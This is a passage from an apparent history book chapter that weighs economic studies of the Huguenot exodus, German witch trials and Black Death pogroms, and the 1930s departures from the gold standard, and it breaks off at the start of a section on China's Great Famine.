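Most of those who fled religious persecution were ordinary people. The largest group to leave France were the Huguenots, Protestants who had enjoyed limited freedom of worship since the Edict of Nantes of 1598. Between 1661 and 1685, Louis XIV issued more than 300 decrees restricting their rights and excluding them from many professions, offices and guilds. He also had soldiers lodge in Protestant homes and mistreat the families until they converted. In October 1685 he revoked the edict. He closed Protestant churches and schools, gave pastors who refused to convert two weeks to leave the country, and forbade other Protestants to leave.

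About 200,000 people left anyway, risking life imprisonment, slavery or death if caught. France had roughly 700,000 to 800,000 Protestants in the early 1680s, so more than half a million stayed. Most of these converted, at least outwardly. Leaving was easier for merchants and craftsmen, who could take money or a trade with them, than for farmers. *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung, 2014) reports that the king had expected to lose only people in debt and people without property or special skills.

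Some 16,000 to 20,000 of the refugees went to Brandenburg-Prussia, a country of about 1.5 million people that had not recovered from the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). Its ruler, Frederick William, invited them three weeks after the revocation. He offered them abandoned houses, business loans and a 15-year exemption from most taxes. But from February 1686 he turned away Huguenots without skills.

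Hornung studied the long-run value of the refugees' skills to Prussia by combining lists of Huguenots from 1700 with a survey of 750 textile manufactories in 1802. Among manufactories with similar numbers of workers and looms and similar spending on materials, output in 1802 was about 1.5 per cent higher for each additional percentage point of Huguenots in the town's population in 1700. Huguenots made up around 6 per cent of the population in the average town that received them, which implies about 9 per cent more output than in a similar town without any.

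To account for the possibility that refugees chose towns with better prospects, Hornung used each town's population losses during the war. Prussian officials tended to send refugees to towns that had lost many people, and plague caused much of this loss. Hornung found no sign that larger or better-connected towns had lost more people. If the losses affected textile production in 1802 only through the arrival of Huguenots, Hornung could use them to isolate the refugees' effect. He predicted each town's Huguenot share from its losses and found that each additional percentage point in the predicted share went with about 1.7 per cent higher textile output.

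This second estimate covers only 186 manufactories in 71 towns, and the losses were a rather weak predictor of where Huguenots settled. A comparison with other industries is more reassuring. If Huguenot towns had just been better for business, their other manufactories should have done better too, but Hornung found no general advantage outside textiles.

Many of the refugees' businesses closed soon after their subsidies ran out, because Prussia had too few customers for luxury goods. By then the refugees had trained local apprentices, so their techniques remained in use after the firms closed.

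In *France's Economic Wound*, Diebolt and Huesler (2025) looked for matching losses in France. They used Protestant church registers to measure how the number of baptisms in each district changed between 1578–1610 and 1679–1692, and linked that change to industrial censuses from 1839 and 1860. They compared districts within the same department, a larger administrative unit, and adjusted for location and how well the land suited wheat.

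Baptisms fell by 20 per cent in the average district. A fall of this size went with 5.8 per cent lower industrial employment in 1839, 4.4 per cent fewer industrial establishments and 5.1 per cent lower male wages. (The paper's abstract calls this 20 per cent fall one standard deviation. The standard deviation in the data is actually 141 percentage points, partly because baptisms in one district rose about tenfold.)

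These results are less convincing than the Prussian ones. They come from only 48 districts and show no clear effect on the total value of industrial production in 1839, although by 1860 it was 2.8 per cent lower. Baptisms are also an imperfect measure of emigration, because they fell when Protestants converted or had fewer children, and after 1685 even families who stayed could no longer legally baptise a child as a Protestant. Diebolt and Huesler acknowledge that some districts may have been declining for other reasons.

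### Did France learn from its losses?

Louis XIV's advisers could see that France was losing useful people, even though nobody in 1685 could have known about wages in 1839. In 1689 his leading military engineer, Vauban, wrote a memorandum calling for the return of the Huguenots and the restoration of the Edict of Nantes. He pointed to the money that had left the country, the damage to industry, and the sailors and soldiers who had joined France's enemies, but Louis did not change the policy.

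One reason is probably that the losses were bearable. The refugees were about 1 per cent of a population of roughly 20 million, so their departure could hurt particular towns and trades without endangering the king's rule. Louis also valued religious unity for its own sake, and evidence that it was expensive did not show that he was wrong to want it. Exit can also remove a government's critics, as Hirschman pointed out. Louis expelled the pastors, who were best placed to organise opposition, and forbade their congregations to follow. Protestants in the Cévennes mountains did rebel in 1702, but the army largely put down the revolt within about two years.

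Other rulers did not take France's experience as a warning either. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered his Protestant subjects to leave. About 20,000 had to go, and most settled in Prussia.

The Church was slow to accept evidence even on a question of fact. It banned Copernicus's book in 1616 and kept it on the Index of Forbidden Books until the nineteenth century, long after astronomers across Europe had accepted that the Earth moves around the Sun.

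France restored legal status to Protestants in 1787. They could now marry and register births without pretending to be Catholic, though only Catholics could worship in public. Much of the pressure for this came from within France. Protestants had kept holding secret services, and many had married in ceremonies that the law did not recognise, which made their children illegitimate. In 1762 a court in Toulouse had sentenced Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant, to death for supposedly murdering his son to stop him converting to Catholicism. Voltaire campaigned to clear Calas's name, and the royal council did so in 1765. The case turned many educated French people against the persecution.

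The earlier exiles may have helped indirectly. Voltaire admired Bayle and drew on his arguments. He also lived close enough to Geneva to leave France quickly if he had to. In his *Treatise on Tolerance* he cited other countries where people of different religions lived together peacefully. Banned books and foreign examples thus reached the French debate, but it is unclear how much they sped up the reform, since they had been available for most of a century before the law changed.

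### The four questions for the Huguenots

The revocation was mainly a value error. Louis wanted a Catholic country, and he succeeded in driving Protestantism out of public life. He was also factually wrong to expect that only poor and unskilled people would leave, so he underestimated the harm the policy would do. But correcting that mistake would not have given him a reason to tolerate Protestants.

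England, the Dutch Republic and Brandenburg-Prussia avoided this mistake, but this is weak evidence that they had better judgement. They were Protestant states, and Frederick William of Brandenburg-Prussia was a Calvinist like the Huguenots. England and the Dutch Republic excluded Catholics from public office and restricted their worship. A Huguenot could be safe in England while an English Catholic was safer in France, although neither government accepted religious freedom for everyone. Refugees could find safety because states persecuted different groups, which was the case in Europe long before many of its states were tolerant.

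France denied Protestants legal status for 102 years. About 200,000 people fled, losing their homes and much of their property. More than half a million others, and then their descendants, had to hide or give up their religion. Leaving helped roughly a quarter of the Protestants living in France when the persecution reached its height.

A later king ended the policy after decades of quiet disobedience and public criticism at home. That could also have happened in a Europe with a single ruler, although critics would have had no foreign territory to rely on, as Voltaire did by living near the border and Bayle did by publishing in Rotterdam.

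## Witch trials and massacres in the Holy Roman Empire

The Holy Roman Empire was a federation of hundreds of territories under an elected emperor, covering most of present-day Germany and parts of its neighbours. It had more governments than most regions of Europe, and its courts executed more people for witchcraft than those of any other region. The historian Dillinger, in *Germany*, puts the number at almost 25,000, about half of the European total, although only about a fifth of Europeans lived there. Borders like those that protected Bayle from the French king also protected small local courts from being overruled.

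### How a witch trial worked

An accusation often began with a quarrel between neighbours or a ruined harvest. The crime consisted of harm done by magic, such as a hailstorm or a dead cow, and dealings with the devil. No witness or physical evidence could prove a pact with the devil, so the court needed a confession, which it usually got by torture.

The Empire's criminal code of 1532, the Carolina, set strict limits on torture. A judge could order it only if he was practically sure of the suspect's guilt, and he had to consult trained lawyers first. A confession was supposed to contain details that "no innocent person can know". The code did not mention pacts with the devil. Dillinger thinks that Germany would never have become the centre of the witch hunts if its courts had kept to these rules.

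Many courts did not follow the imperial criminal code. Princes and self-governing cities had insisted on a clause that let them replace it with their own laws, and in 1572 Saxony made a pact with the devil a capital crime. Elsewhere, judges with no legal training ignored the code's limits. Writers on witchcraft gave them an excuse by calling it an exceptional crime, to which normal rules of proof did not apply. The French jurist Jean Bodin argued that ordinary procedure would not punish one witch in a million.

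Ordinary rules of proof can limit the harm a false belief does, because a court that requires evidence will acquit most people accused of an imaginary crime. Without those rules, each confession could supply the names of new suspects. The territory of Trier executed almost 90 per cent of the people it tried for witchcraft. In 1589 it executed Diederich Flade, a judge who had himself sentenced several people to be burned as witches.

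### How the trials spread

Belief in witches was old, but the theory that they belonged to a satanic conspiracy took shape only in the fifteenth century. Its best-known advocate was Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor. Church authorities had obstructed his hunts, and critics said he persecuted people without grounds. In 1484 a chaplain invited him to the city of Ravensburg, where his investigation led to the execution of two women. Like Columbus, Kramer needed approval from only one government. A few years later he published a handbook for judges, the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches").

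Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether trials spread through the *Malleus* and through the example of neighbouring cities. They collected data on 553 cities between 1400 and 1679, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. For the years up to 1650, they estimated how a city's odds of holding its first trial changed with the number of *Malleus* editions published in the previous ten years and the number of people other cities had tried in that time, giving more weight to nearby trials. They controlled for weather, religious battles, trade links and the type of city government.

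The odds of a first trial were about 30 per cent higher when printers had recently issued about three editions instead of one. Distance from the printing city made no difference, perhaps because books travel easily. A city was unlikely to start holding trials unless there were trials nearby, and cities with more trade links were more likely to start. Trade seems to have spread a bad idea here, whereas Hume had expected trade between neighbouring states to expose such ideas.

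Self-government did not help either. Free and imperial cities, which answered only to the emperor, had nearly five times the odds of other cities. Members of the Hanseatic League, a northern trading alliance, had only about an eighth of the odds of non-members, but they were also further from the places that printed the *Malleus*. (Both figures follow from the paper's table of estimates. Its text gives slightly different ones.)

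The data cannot show who read the book, and they leave out villages, where many of the worst hunts took place. Neighbouring cities may also have shared some cause that the study did not measure. Still, we would expect this pattern if councils copied each other. As the example of the ten jurisdictions showed, even random copying can lead every jurisdiction into the same error, and here the copying seems to have favoured the error for several generations.

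Comparing results did not expose the mistake, because no outcome clearly counted against a witch hunt. If a good harvest followed, the hunt seemed to have worked, and if the hail came back, people could conclude that some witches had escaped. A neighbouring territory that held no trials could look negligent rather than wise.

### Churches competing for followers

In *Witch Trials*, Leeson and Russ (2017) trace much of the pressure for trials to religious rivalry. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers in the same regions. Most people believed in witches and wanted protection from them, so a church could advertise its power over the devil by prosecuting witches. At Christmas 1628, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count for more trials because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were "beginning to uproot this weed", and he agreed.

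To test the theory, Leeson and Russ gathered records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They measured religious rivalry by the locations and dates of 424 battles in Europe's wars of religion. Between 1500 and 1699, each additional battle in a country and decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people being tried, or 3 per cent after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Battles in later decades did not predict earlier trials, which supports the theory. The number of trials also fell sharply after 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each territory in the Empire and left the churches less to compete for.

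However, war also disrupts government, so counting battles cannot separate the effects of religious rivalry from those of a breakdown of order. Doten-Snitker and colleagues found that first trials were more common after decades with many battles, but less common in the cities closest to the fighting. The timing therefore fits the theory better than the geography does, although first trials are a different measure from the number of people tried.

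If Leeson and Russ are even partly right, their finding is a problem for the idea that competition makes governments serve people better, because in their account competing authorities supplied the witch trials that the public wanted. Dillinger describes something similar in the city of Reutlingen, though without any contest between churches. Rivals for council seats there won support by promising action against witches, and the trials stopped once the winners felt secure.

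### Courts that answered to someone

France had far fewer trials than the Empire, and they declined earlier. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, credit the growth of the central state. They studied more than 2,000 trials between 1550 and 1700, comparing 21 regions over three periods and using taxes per head to measure the crown's reach. A rise of one standard deviation in a region's taxes went with roughly half as many trials. Twelve regions held trials in the first period, seven in the second and three in the last. Collecting taxes required standard legal procedures, and judges who had to follow them found it hard to convict a witch, though the crown had not raised taxes for that purpose.

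A few regions account for most of the French trials, so this correlation is not decisive. The record of appeals is more direct evidence. The Parlement of Paris, the country's highest court, approved only 74 of the 249 death sentences that reached it before 1600, and fewer than 5 per cent between 1611 and 1640. In 1670 an apprentice weaver called Bacqué toured about 30 villages in the south-west and identified 6,210 of their inhabitants as witches. Counsellors from the regional court had started proceedings when Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, annulled the prosecutions and had Bacqué moved to the Bastille.

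A central court could do better than local ones without being any wiser about witches, because trials in one region spread fear to the next. This is a spillover, and Johnson and Koyama built a model of it. Each of two regions has a court that chooses how far to relax its rules of proof, a quantity called s. The public in each region demands a relaxation of θ + βs′, where θ is its own fear of witches, s′ is the other court's choice, and β is how strongly fear spreads. A court loses (s − demand)²/2 by disappointing the public and γs²/2 through the expense and disorder of trials. If each court minimises only its own losses, both choose

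s = θ / (1 + γ − β)

A central court that minimises the losses of both regions together chooses

s = θ(1 − β) / (γ + (1 − β)²)

With θ and γ equal to 1 and β equal to 0.5, the local courts choose 0.67 and the central court chooses 0.40. (The published formula for the central court contains an algebra error and would give 0.33.) If fear does not spread, β is zero and every court chooses 0.5, so the central court's advantage comes entirely from the spillover.

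The model assumes that the central court dislikes disorder as much as the local courts do. A king eager to hunt witches could have used the same power to hunt them everywhere. Fifteen years after Colbert stopped the trials in the south-west, the same French government revoked the Edict of Nantes.

In Spain, too, a centralised institution, the Inquisition, curbed witch trials but went on persecuting people it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. In 1610 its tribunal at Logroño burned six people as witches during a panic in the north. One of the tribunal's own inquisitors, Alonso de Salazar Frías, then questioned hundreds of people in the area and reported that he had found no proof of witchcraft. The Inquisition's central council in Madrid sided with him and in 1614 issued strict rules of evidence. Johnson and Koyama note that inquisitors had to consider natural causes for whatever the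 supposed witches had done, and that trials largely ceased after 1611.

### Did strong government matter?

Leeson and Russ also tested the effect of state capacity and concluded that it was unimportant compared with religious rivalry. Their evidence is thin. They had tax figures for only six countries, which gave them 58 observations. Those countries did not include Germany or Switzerland, which accounted for about 61 per cent of the people in their trial records. In one version of the test, lower taxes were associated with more trials, and the effect was nearly as large as that of battles. Taxes had no effect in the version that adjusted for population.

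The two pairs of researchers also compared different things. A country's average tax revenue is weak evidence of whether anyone supervised its village courts, whereas differences in revenue between French regions may show how far the king's officials could reach. Spain's record is consistent with both theories, because it had a centralised Inquisition and hardly any Protestants. Johnson and Koyama also had no tax data for the Empire, where most of the victims died, so neither statistical study settles the question there.

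Comparisons between German neighbours help to fill this gap. After 1572, local courts in the duchy of Württemberg had to report every criminal trial to a central council dominated by trained lawyers, which decided whether the courts could use torture. Württemberg had about 430,000 people and executed about 180 for witchcraft. The neighbouring county of Hohenberg had about 15,000 people and executed about 440, some 70 times as many per head. Dillinger finds the same pattern more widely. The worst hunts took place where a small body, whether a bishop's special court or a committee of villagers, could take a suspect from accusation to execution without outside review.

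This supports Johnson and Koyama on the value of supervision, since Württemberg's villages had effective supervision from above and Hohenberg's did not. Religious rivalry may still have increased the demand for trials wherever supervision was missing. The comparison is not an argument for a single ruler, because Württemberg was one state among hundreds.

The Empire's own institutions sometimes intervened in local trials. Its Chamber Court judged complaints strictly by the Carolina, and its criticism helped to end some regional hunts. When complaints about unjust trials in the county of Hohenems reached Emperor Leopold I, he appointed a powerful neighbour, the prince abbot of Kempten, to lead an investigation. As a result, the count lost two lordships, which became the principality of Liechtenstein. But such help usually reached only suspects with the money and knowledge to ask for it.

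### The massacres of 1348–1350

In 1348, more than a century before Kramer's book, a false rumour spread from Switzerland through the Empire that Jews were causing the approaching Black Death by poisoning wells. Officials tortured Jews until they confessed, and town councils supplied the confessions as proof. Matching confessions from many towns could seem to corroborate the rumour, but they were not evidence because they had been extracted under torture.

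*Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* (Finley and Koyama, 2018) found that violence against Jews was worse under bishops, archbishops and free cities than under the emperor. The 2016 working-paper version graded the fate of 340 Jewish communities from 1 (escaped harm) to 5 (wiped out). Only 37 escaped harm. After allowing for trade, earlier pogroms and the spread of the plague, the violence was about 0.8 points worse in free cities, 1.1 in bishops' seats and 1.2 in archbishops' seats than elsewhere.

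Their explanation is that rulers protected Jews mainly as a source of tax. The Church condemned lending at interest among Christians, so Jewish moneylenders were profitable to tax. In a simple version of their model, a single ruler collects the most by taking half of the lenders' earnings. If two rulers tax the same lenders separately, each takes a third, lending shrinks by a third, and each ruler collects 44 per cent of what a single ruler would. Each therefore has less reason to defend the Jewish community against a mob or a hostile council.

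"Elsewhere" in the working paper includes the lands of secular princes, so its comparison is not only with places under the emperor's own rule. The emperor, Charles IV, was also an unreliable protector. He defended the Jews of Prague, where his authority was secure, but he sent Nuremberg's council a letter excusing it in advance for any harm to the city's Jews. The townspeople killed them in late 1349.

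*Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) also found that economic usefulness gave Jewish communities some protection. Of the 124 towns it studied in nine present-day countries, about half persecuted their Jewish community. Persecution was less likely where more people had died of the plague, probably because the survivors needed Jewish lenders and traders more. It was more likely where people were inclined to believe the accusations. Pope Clement VI condemned the attacks twice, but he could not make the Empire's towns obey him.

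### Territories and critics that resisted

Defenders of fragmentation can point to the places that did not join the witch hunts. The Palatinate executed nobody for witchcraft, while neighbouring Trier executed about 700 people. Frankfurt and Nuremberg, two of the Empire's largest cities, also seem to have executed no one. A single government run by zealots might have left no such exceptions. In 1612 Bavaria passed one of the harshest witchcraft laws in German history, but a determined group of officials stopped its publication. An emperor who passed a similar law without such opposition could have done far more damage.

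These exceptions show that the damage could be contained, but they did little to correct it elsewhere. Trier had two great waves of trials, in the 1580s and 1590s and again in the 1620s, even though it bordered the Palatinate, one of the exceptions, throughout.

Critics also worked within the divided Empire. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit, published an attack on the trials in 1631, anonymously and in a Protestant town. He dedicated it to the German princes and blamed them for letting ill-trained judges torture people as they pleased. He also hinted at a secret that he would tell any prince who met him in person. Dillinger takes the secret to be that witches did not exist. Because the Empire had many princes, Spee had many people who might listen. Christian Thomasius, a law professor who wrote expert opinions for German courts, published further attacks in 1701 and 1712, but by then the worst hunts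 were long over. Salazar's success in Spain shows that a critic could also work within a centralised institution, where Salazar needed to persuade only one council.

### The four questions

The trials and the pogroms rested on factual errors about what caused hail and plague, and on the value judgement that a court could torture people on mere suspicion. Governments stopped the witch trials, and with them most of the harm, before they gave up the belief in witches. Colbert was mainly concerned with public order, and the English jurist William Blackstone still defended the existence of witchcraft in the 1760s.

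About three quarters of the 553 cities have no recorded witch trial, although the records are incomplete and some cities may never have faced an accusation. Württemberg and the Palatinate are better evidence of good judgement, because they had working criminal courts and chose to restrain them. Very few communities in the Empire avoided violence against Jews in 1348–1350.

German witch trials lasted from the late fifteenth century to the second half of the eighteenth, with peaks around 1590 and 1630. By the second peak, France's highest court was rejecting nearly all death sentences for witchcraft. The pogroms lasted only about three years, but chroniclers reported thousands of deaths in cities such as Strasbourg and Mainz, and nobody corrected the error in time to save most of the communities.

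Orders from rulers ended most of the witch trials. After the Thirty Years' War, princes took control of local courts, often to strengthen their own authority. Trier's archbishop banned the trials in 1652, Württemberg sent soldiers to stop a town's hunt, and in 1714 the king of Prussia reserved the final verdict for himself. Copying then helped end the remaining trials. Once several important principalities had reformed their courts, witch trials lost legitimacy, and even badly organised governments no longer dared to hold them.

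## Countries leaving the gold standard in the 1930s

During the Great Depression, most governments followed the gold standard, which made the slump worse. They abandoned it at different times between 1929 and 1936, while their statistical offices recorded prices, wages and output. These records gave them much better evidence of whether their policies worked than courts that burned witches had. Their experience shows whether separate countries can abandon a harmful rule they share, and whether the first to leave persuade the rest.

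### How the gold standard spread falling prices

A country on the gold standard promised to exchange its money for gold at a fixed price and to let people move gold freely across its borders. The price of an ounce was 20.67 dollars in the United States and about 4.25 pounds in Britain, so a pound was worth about 4.86 dollars. A central bank's gold holdings limited how much money it could issue.

When the United States tightened monetary policy in the late 1920s, investors had a reason to move money there, and other countries risked losing gold. To keep it, their central banks had to raise interest rates too, which discouraged borrowing and spending and pushed prices down. France added to the pressure by drawing more than 30 billion francs in gold from foreign central banks between 1928 and 1931. Countries that lost gold had to shrink their money supply, but those that gained it did not have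 to expand theirs.

Falling prices did damage because wages and debts were fixed in money terms. If a factory's prices fell by a fifth and its wages stayed the same, it had to sell a quarter more goods to pay each worker. Many factories cut jobs instead. Irwin notes in *Did France Cause the Great Depression?* that countries outside the gold standard avoided the Depression almost entirely, and that countries on it did not start to recover until they left. The slump was a correlated error caused by the rule these countries shared.

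Governments had good reasons for adopting the rule. Several had suffered severe inflation after the First World War, and returning to gold had helped end it.

### The order of departure

Argentina left the gold standard in December 1929. In May 1931 Austria's largest bank collapsed, and in July Germany and Hungary restricted the purchase of foreign currency, though neither formally changed its currency's value in gold. Britain was losing gold quickly and left in September 1931. Canada, Denmark, Sweden, New Zealand and British India left the same month, Finland in October and Japan in December.

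South Africa followed in December 1932 and the United States in April 1933, a month after Franklin Roosevelt became president. Belgium left in March 1935. France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Dutch East Indies stayed on gold until September 1936, and Poland devalued in October.

### Depreciation and recovery

Economists long dismissed these departures as useless or as a way of stealing trade from neighbours. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, challenged that view by comparing Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. They measured how much of its 1929 gold value each currency still had in 1935, and how industrial production had changed over the same years. The line that best fits the ten countries is

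production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency in 1935

where both quantities are 100 in 1929. The pound had fallen to 59, for which the line predicts production 13 per cent above its 1929 level. For a currency that had kept its full gold value, as the franc had, it predicts production 15 per cent below. The relationship is statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, even with only ten countries, and accounts for a little over half of the variation between them.

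Eichengreen and Sachs fitted similar lines for the ways a cheaper currency might help. The table gives the changes between 1929 and 1935 that these lines imply.

| | Currency kept its gold value | Currency lost 41 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −15% | +13% |
| Wages relative to wholesale prices | +38% | +11% |
| Export volume | −36% | −5% |
| Central bank interest rate (excluding Germany and Italy) | −0.8 points | −2.4 points |
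| Gold reserves | −40% | +34% |

Countries that devalued had lower labour costs, sold more abroad and could cut interest rates further. The link between devaluation and wages is the weakest of these and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Belgium did worse than its exchange rate would suggest, probably because it had only just devalued.

*The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression* (Bernanke and James, 1991) extended the comparison to 24 countries and also found that those that stayed on gold had worse depressions. *Swiss Exchange Rate Policy in the 1930s* (Bordo, Helbling and James, 2006) estimated by simulation that Swiss output in 1935 would have been about 18 per cent higher if the country had devalued with Britain in 1931, and about 15 per cent higher if it had devalued in 1933.

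### What happened month by month

*The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2023) uses monthly and quarterly data for 27 countries, because annual figures cannot show whether conditions changed when a country left gold or at some other point in the same year. It focuses on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A company that pays 5 per cent on a loan and expects prices to fall by 10 per cent a year faces a real rate of 15 per cent, so it has little reason to borrow to build a factory.

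Because nobody surveyed inflation expectations in the 1930s, Ellison and colleagues estimated them with a forecasting method that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later used, using only data available at the time. Real interest rates had fallen within six months of departure in all 11 countries with a clear departure date and enough data. After a year they were down by 21 percentage points in the United States and by an average of 8.4 points in the other ten. Higher expected inflation accounted for 7.8 points of that average fall, as people stopped expecting prices to keep falling.

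Real interest rates might have fallen in 1932 anyway, so Ellison and colleagues also compared seven countries that left the gold standard between September and December 1931 with ten that left after March 1933. The early group's average real rate fell from 16.8 per cent in the six months before September 1931 to 10.2 per cent in the six months after December, while the late group's rose from 13.1 to 14.4 per cent. The early group's rate therefore fell by 7.9 percentage points relative to the late group's.

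The early leavers started with higher real interest rates, which might have fallen further even if they had stayed on gold. Ellison and colleagues therefore built a stand-in for each early leaver from a mixture of countries that had stayed. Denmark's was 85 per cent the Netherlands, 12 per cent the Dutch East Indies and 3 per cent Italy, which matched Denmark's real interest rate before it left. They could build good stand-ins for only five countries. In all five cases, the stand-in's real rate stayed high for at least a year while the actual country's fell.

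The evidence on output is thinner, because only seven countries had suitable monthly figures. Britain's recovery was slow to start, and Canadian industrial production kept falling for a year after the country left gold. Leaving gold allowed a government to expand the money supply, but many of the countries that left early were slow to do so. Money supplies in the countries linked to the pound hardly grew in 1932, when their governments still held the beliefs behind the gold standard.

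### How clean is the comparison?

This is one of the best historical tests of whether political fragmentation helps correct errors. Many countries on the gold standard suffered the same kind of shock, and they left it on dates that historians can mostly establish to the month. Their governments also largely agreed on what they wanted, since none wanted factories to sit idle, so the results are easier to judge than those of a religious persecution.

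The main objection is that governments chose when to leave. Countries may have left because they were about to recover, in which case the comparison would overstate the effect of leaving. Eichengreen and Sachs replied that devaluation came before recovery in every case. They also argued that attitudes to gold went back to the 1920s. Britain had restored the pound's pre-war gold value in 1925 without a great inflation, and gave up gold with few regrets. The franc had collapsed between 1922 and 1926, and the French public associated devaluation with that disaster. Ellison and colleagues used countries' experience in the 1920s to isolate the effect of leaving. They estimated that a 30 per cent depreciation cut the real interest rate by about 6 percentage points, but their sample included only 11 European countries.

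Wolf (2008), in *Scylla and Charybdis*, studied monthly data for eight European countries and found that they were also more likely to leave the gold standard after prices had fallen sharply, bank deposits had shrunk or reserves had run low. The countries in most trouble therefore tended to leave first. A badly hit economy may recover strongly whatever its government does, but this is unlikely to explain Eichengreen and Sachs's main result, because they measured production against 1929 rather than the bottom of the slump.

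There were also fewer independent decisions than countries. British India left the gold standard in the same month as Britain, and the Dutch East Indies in the same month as the Netherlands, because colonies did not set their own monetary policy.

### Costs for the countries that stayed

Part of the gap between the two groups may exist because the leavers harmed the stayers. When the pound fell, British goods became cheaper abroad and French goods became harder to sell. Devaluation could also help other countries, because the devaluing central bank's gold was now worth more in its own currency and could back more money. If the bank issued enough new money, interest rates would fall abroad too. In Eichengreen and Sachs's model, other countries could benefit only if some gold flowed to them from the devaluing country.

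Gold actually flowed the other way, as the last row of the table shows. Eichengreen and Sachs concluded that individual devaluations harmed other countries, so the gap in output between leavers and stayers overstates what the world as a whole gained. The problem looks smaller for real interest rates. The early leavers' real rate fell by 6.6 points, while the late leavers' rose by only 1.3, so most of the difference would remain even if the early leavers had caused all of that rise.

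Countries that stayed on the gold standard shifted some of the economic harm to their trading partners. *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009) found that they used tariffs, import quotas and currency restrictions more than countries that had left. Countries still on gold could not make their exports cheaper by devaluing, so they cut imports instead.

### Why the last countries held on

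The largest group of countries left the gold standard within weeks of Britain, before there were any results to learn from. If governments had been learning from each other's results, we would expect few departures in 1932 and many more once the recoveries were visible. Britain left because it was running out of gold. Several of the countries that followed were not in crisis and left by choice, but they were copying a trading partner's decision.

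Wolf's estimates fit this reading. A country was more likely to stay on gold while its main trading partner did, but the departures of Britain and the United States had no clear effect on other countries after he controlled for other factors. His sample contains only eight departures, and his first models use 16 explanatory factors, so his individual estimates are uncertain. Like Wolf, Wandschneider found that democracies left earlier. Her study of 24 countries also found that countries stayed longer if they were rich, were international lenders or had experienced hyperinflation.

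France knew about Britain's experience but did not think it applied. According to *Managing the Franc Poincaré* (1991), the French studied Britain's departure from gold and were reassured, because Britain had yielded to pressures that a country with large gold reserves and little foreign lending did not need to fear. This view was reasonable in 1931, when French unemployment was below the European average and gold was still arriving. But the French were considering whether they would be forced to leave, when it would have been more useful to ask whether leaving would make France better off.

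By mid-1933 France's industrial recovery had stalled while other countries' continued. The politician Paul Reynaud told parliament in June 1934 that France and the other countries still on gold had become the most expensive in the world. Until then devaluation had been a fringe idea, and France adopted it only after two more years and a run on its reserves. Savers began withdrawing bank deposits around the end of 1935, and the withdrawals sped up sharply after the left-wing Popular Front won the election of May 1936. The new government nevertheless spent the summer trying to arrange a joint devaluation with Britain and the United States. In September it announced a large rearmament programme, more money left the country, and France devalued the franc.

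Poland stayed on gold until 1936 because its military government feared Germany and the Soviet Union and wanted French loans to modernise its army. Wolf's model suggests that Poland would have left in December 1932 if it had traded as little with France as Czechoslovakia did. Trade with France may be a proxy for the two countries' alliance in this estimate. Bordo and colleagues attribute Switzerland's delay in leaving partly to cautious policymaking and partly to divisions between interest groups.

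Better results elsewhere did not persuade a government if it thought its own situation was different or valued something else the old policy protected. The question was largely factual and the statistics were published, but comparison with other countries still took years to have an effect, and it is hard to find a country where it was clearly decisive.

### What a world monetary authority could have done

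A single authority could have raised the price of gold by the same percentage in every currency on the same day. Exchange rates would not have moved, so no country would have taken customers from another. In the model of Eichengreen and Sachs, such a change has no effect if central banks leave the money supply unchanged. If they expand it in line with the new value of their gold, interest rates fall and output rises everywhere.

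Countries left the gold standard one at a time, which did harm that a joint departure would have avoided. Each devaluation made investors wonder which currency would be next, and central banks swapped foreign currency for gold, which tightened money further. *Relaxing the External Constraint* finds that exchange rates became more variable and harder to predict. It also concludes that, without international coordination, depreciation was necessary for the policies that brought recovery. Governments tried to coordinate at a 1933 conference in London, but it broke down after Roosevelt refused to stabilise the dollar.

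This argument assumes an authority that understood the problem. In 1931 most central bankers believed in gold, and the United States and France, whose large reserves would probably have given them the most influence, were both committed to it. A world authority run by such people might have kept every country on gold until 1933 or later. There would then have been no British or Swedish recovery as evidence against the policy, and Spain, which never rejoined the gold standard after the First World War, would have been on it too. Because countries decided separately, they left gold slowly and in a disorderly way, but they could do so before the world's monetary experts had changed their minds.

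### The four questions

Governments mistakenly defended their currencies' fixed value in gold while prices and output collapsed. This was mainly a factual error, because they expected gold to restore confidence and trade. Values played some part, since stable money protected savers while much of the harm fell on the unemployed.

Spain avoided the mistake of joining the gold standard, though it could hardly have foreseen the Depression when it stayed out. Nearly every other country in these studies joined, and they differed mainly in how long they took to leave.

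Britain left the gold standard about two years after the slump began, the United States less than four years after, and France about seven. The five countries that waited until the autumn of 1936 had about 145 million people, according to censuses from around 1930, and two fifths of them lived in the Dutch East Indies.

Britain and France left the gold standard when they were losing gold, and much of Scandinavia and the British Empire left because Britain had. The United States changed course under a new president during a banking crisis. Copying sped up the correction, but countries mostly copied a partner's decision rather than a proven success. None of the independent countries needed permission to leave, whereas the Dutch East Indies had to wait for the Netherlands.

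## Famine and local policy trials in China

Countries that disagreed about the gold standard in the 1930s could each act on their own view, but in Communist China one government set farm policy for more than a fifth of the world's people. That policy led to the deadliest famine in history, from 1959 to 1961. Twenty years later, the government abandoned collective farming after villages in one poor province had tried an alternative.

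Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Nobody counted the dead reliably at the time, so researchers infer the total from later censuses and incomplete local records. Most of the victims lived in the countryside, where the food was grown.

### How false harvest reports raised the quotas

By 1958 the government had merged family farms into collectives, banned private grain stores and stopped peasants from moving away. Each autumn it took a quota of grain from every area, a process called procurement. It used this grain to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. Villagers ate the rest in communal kitchens.

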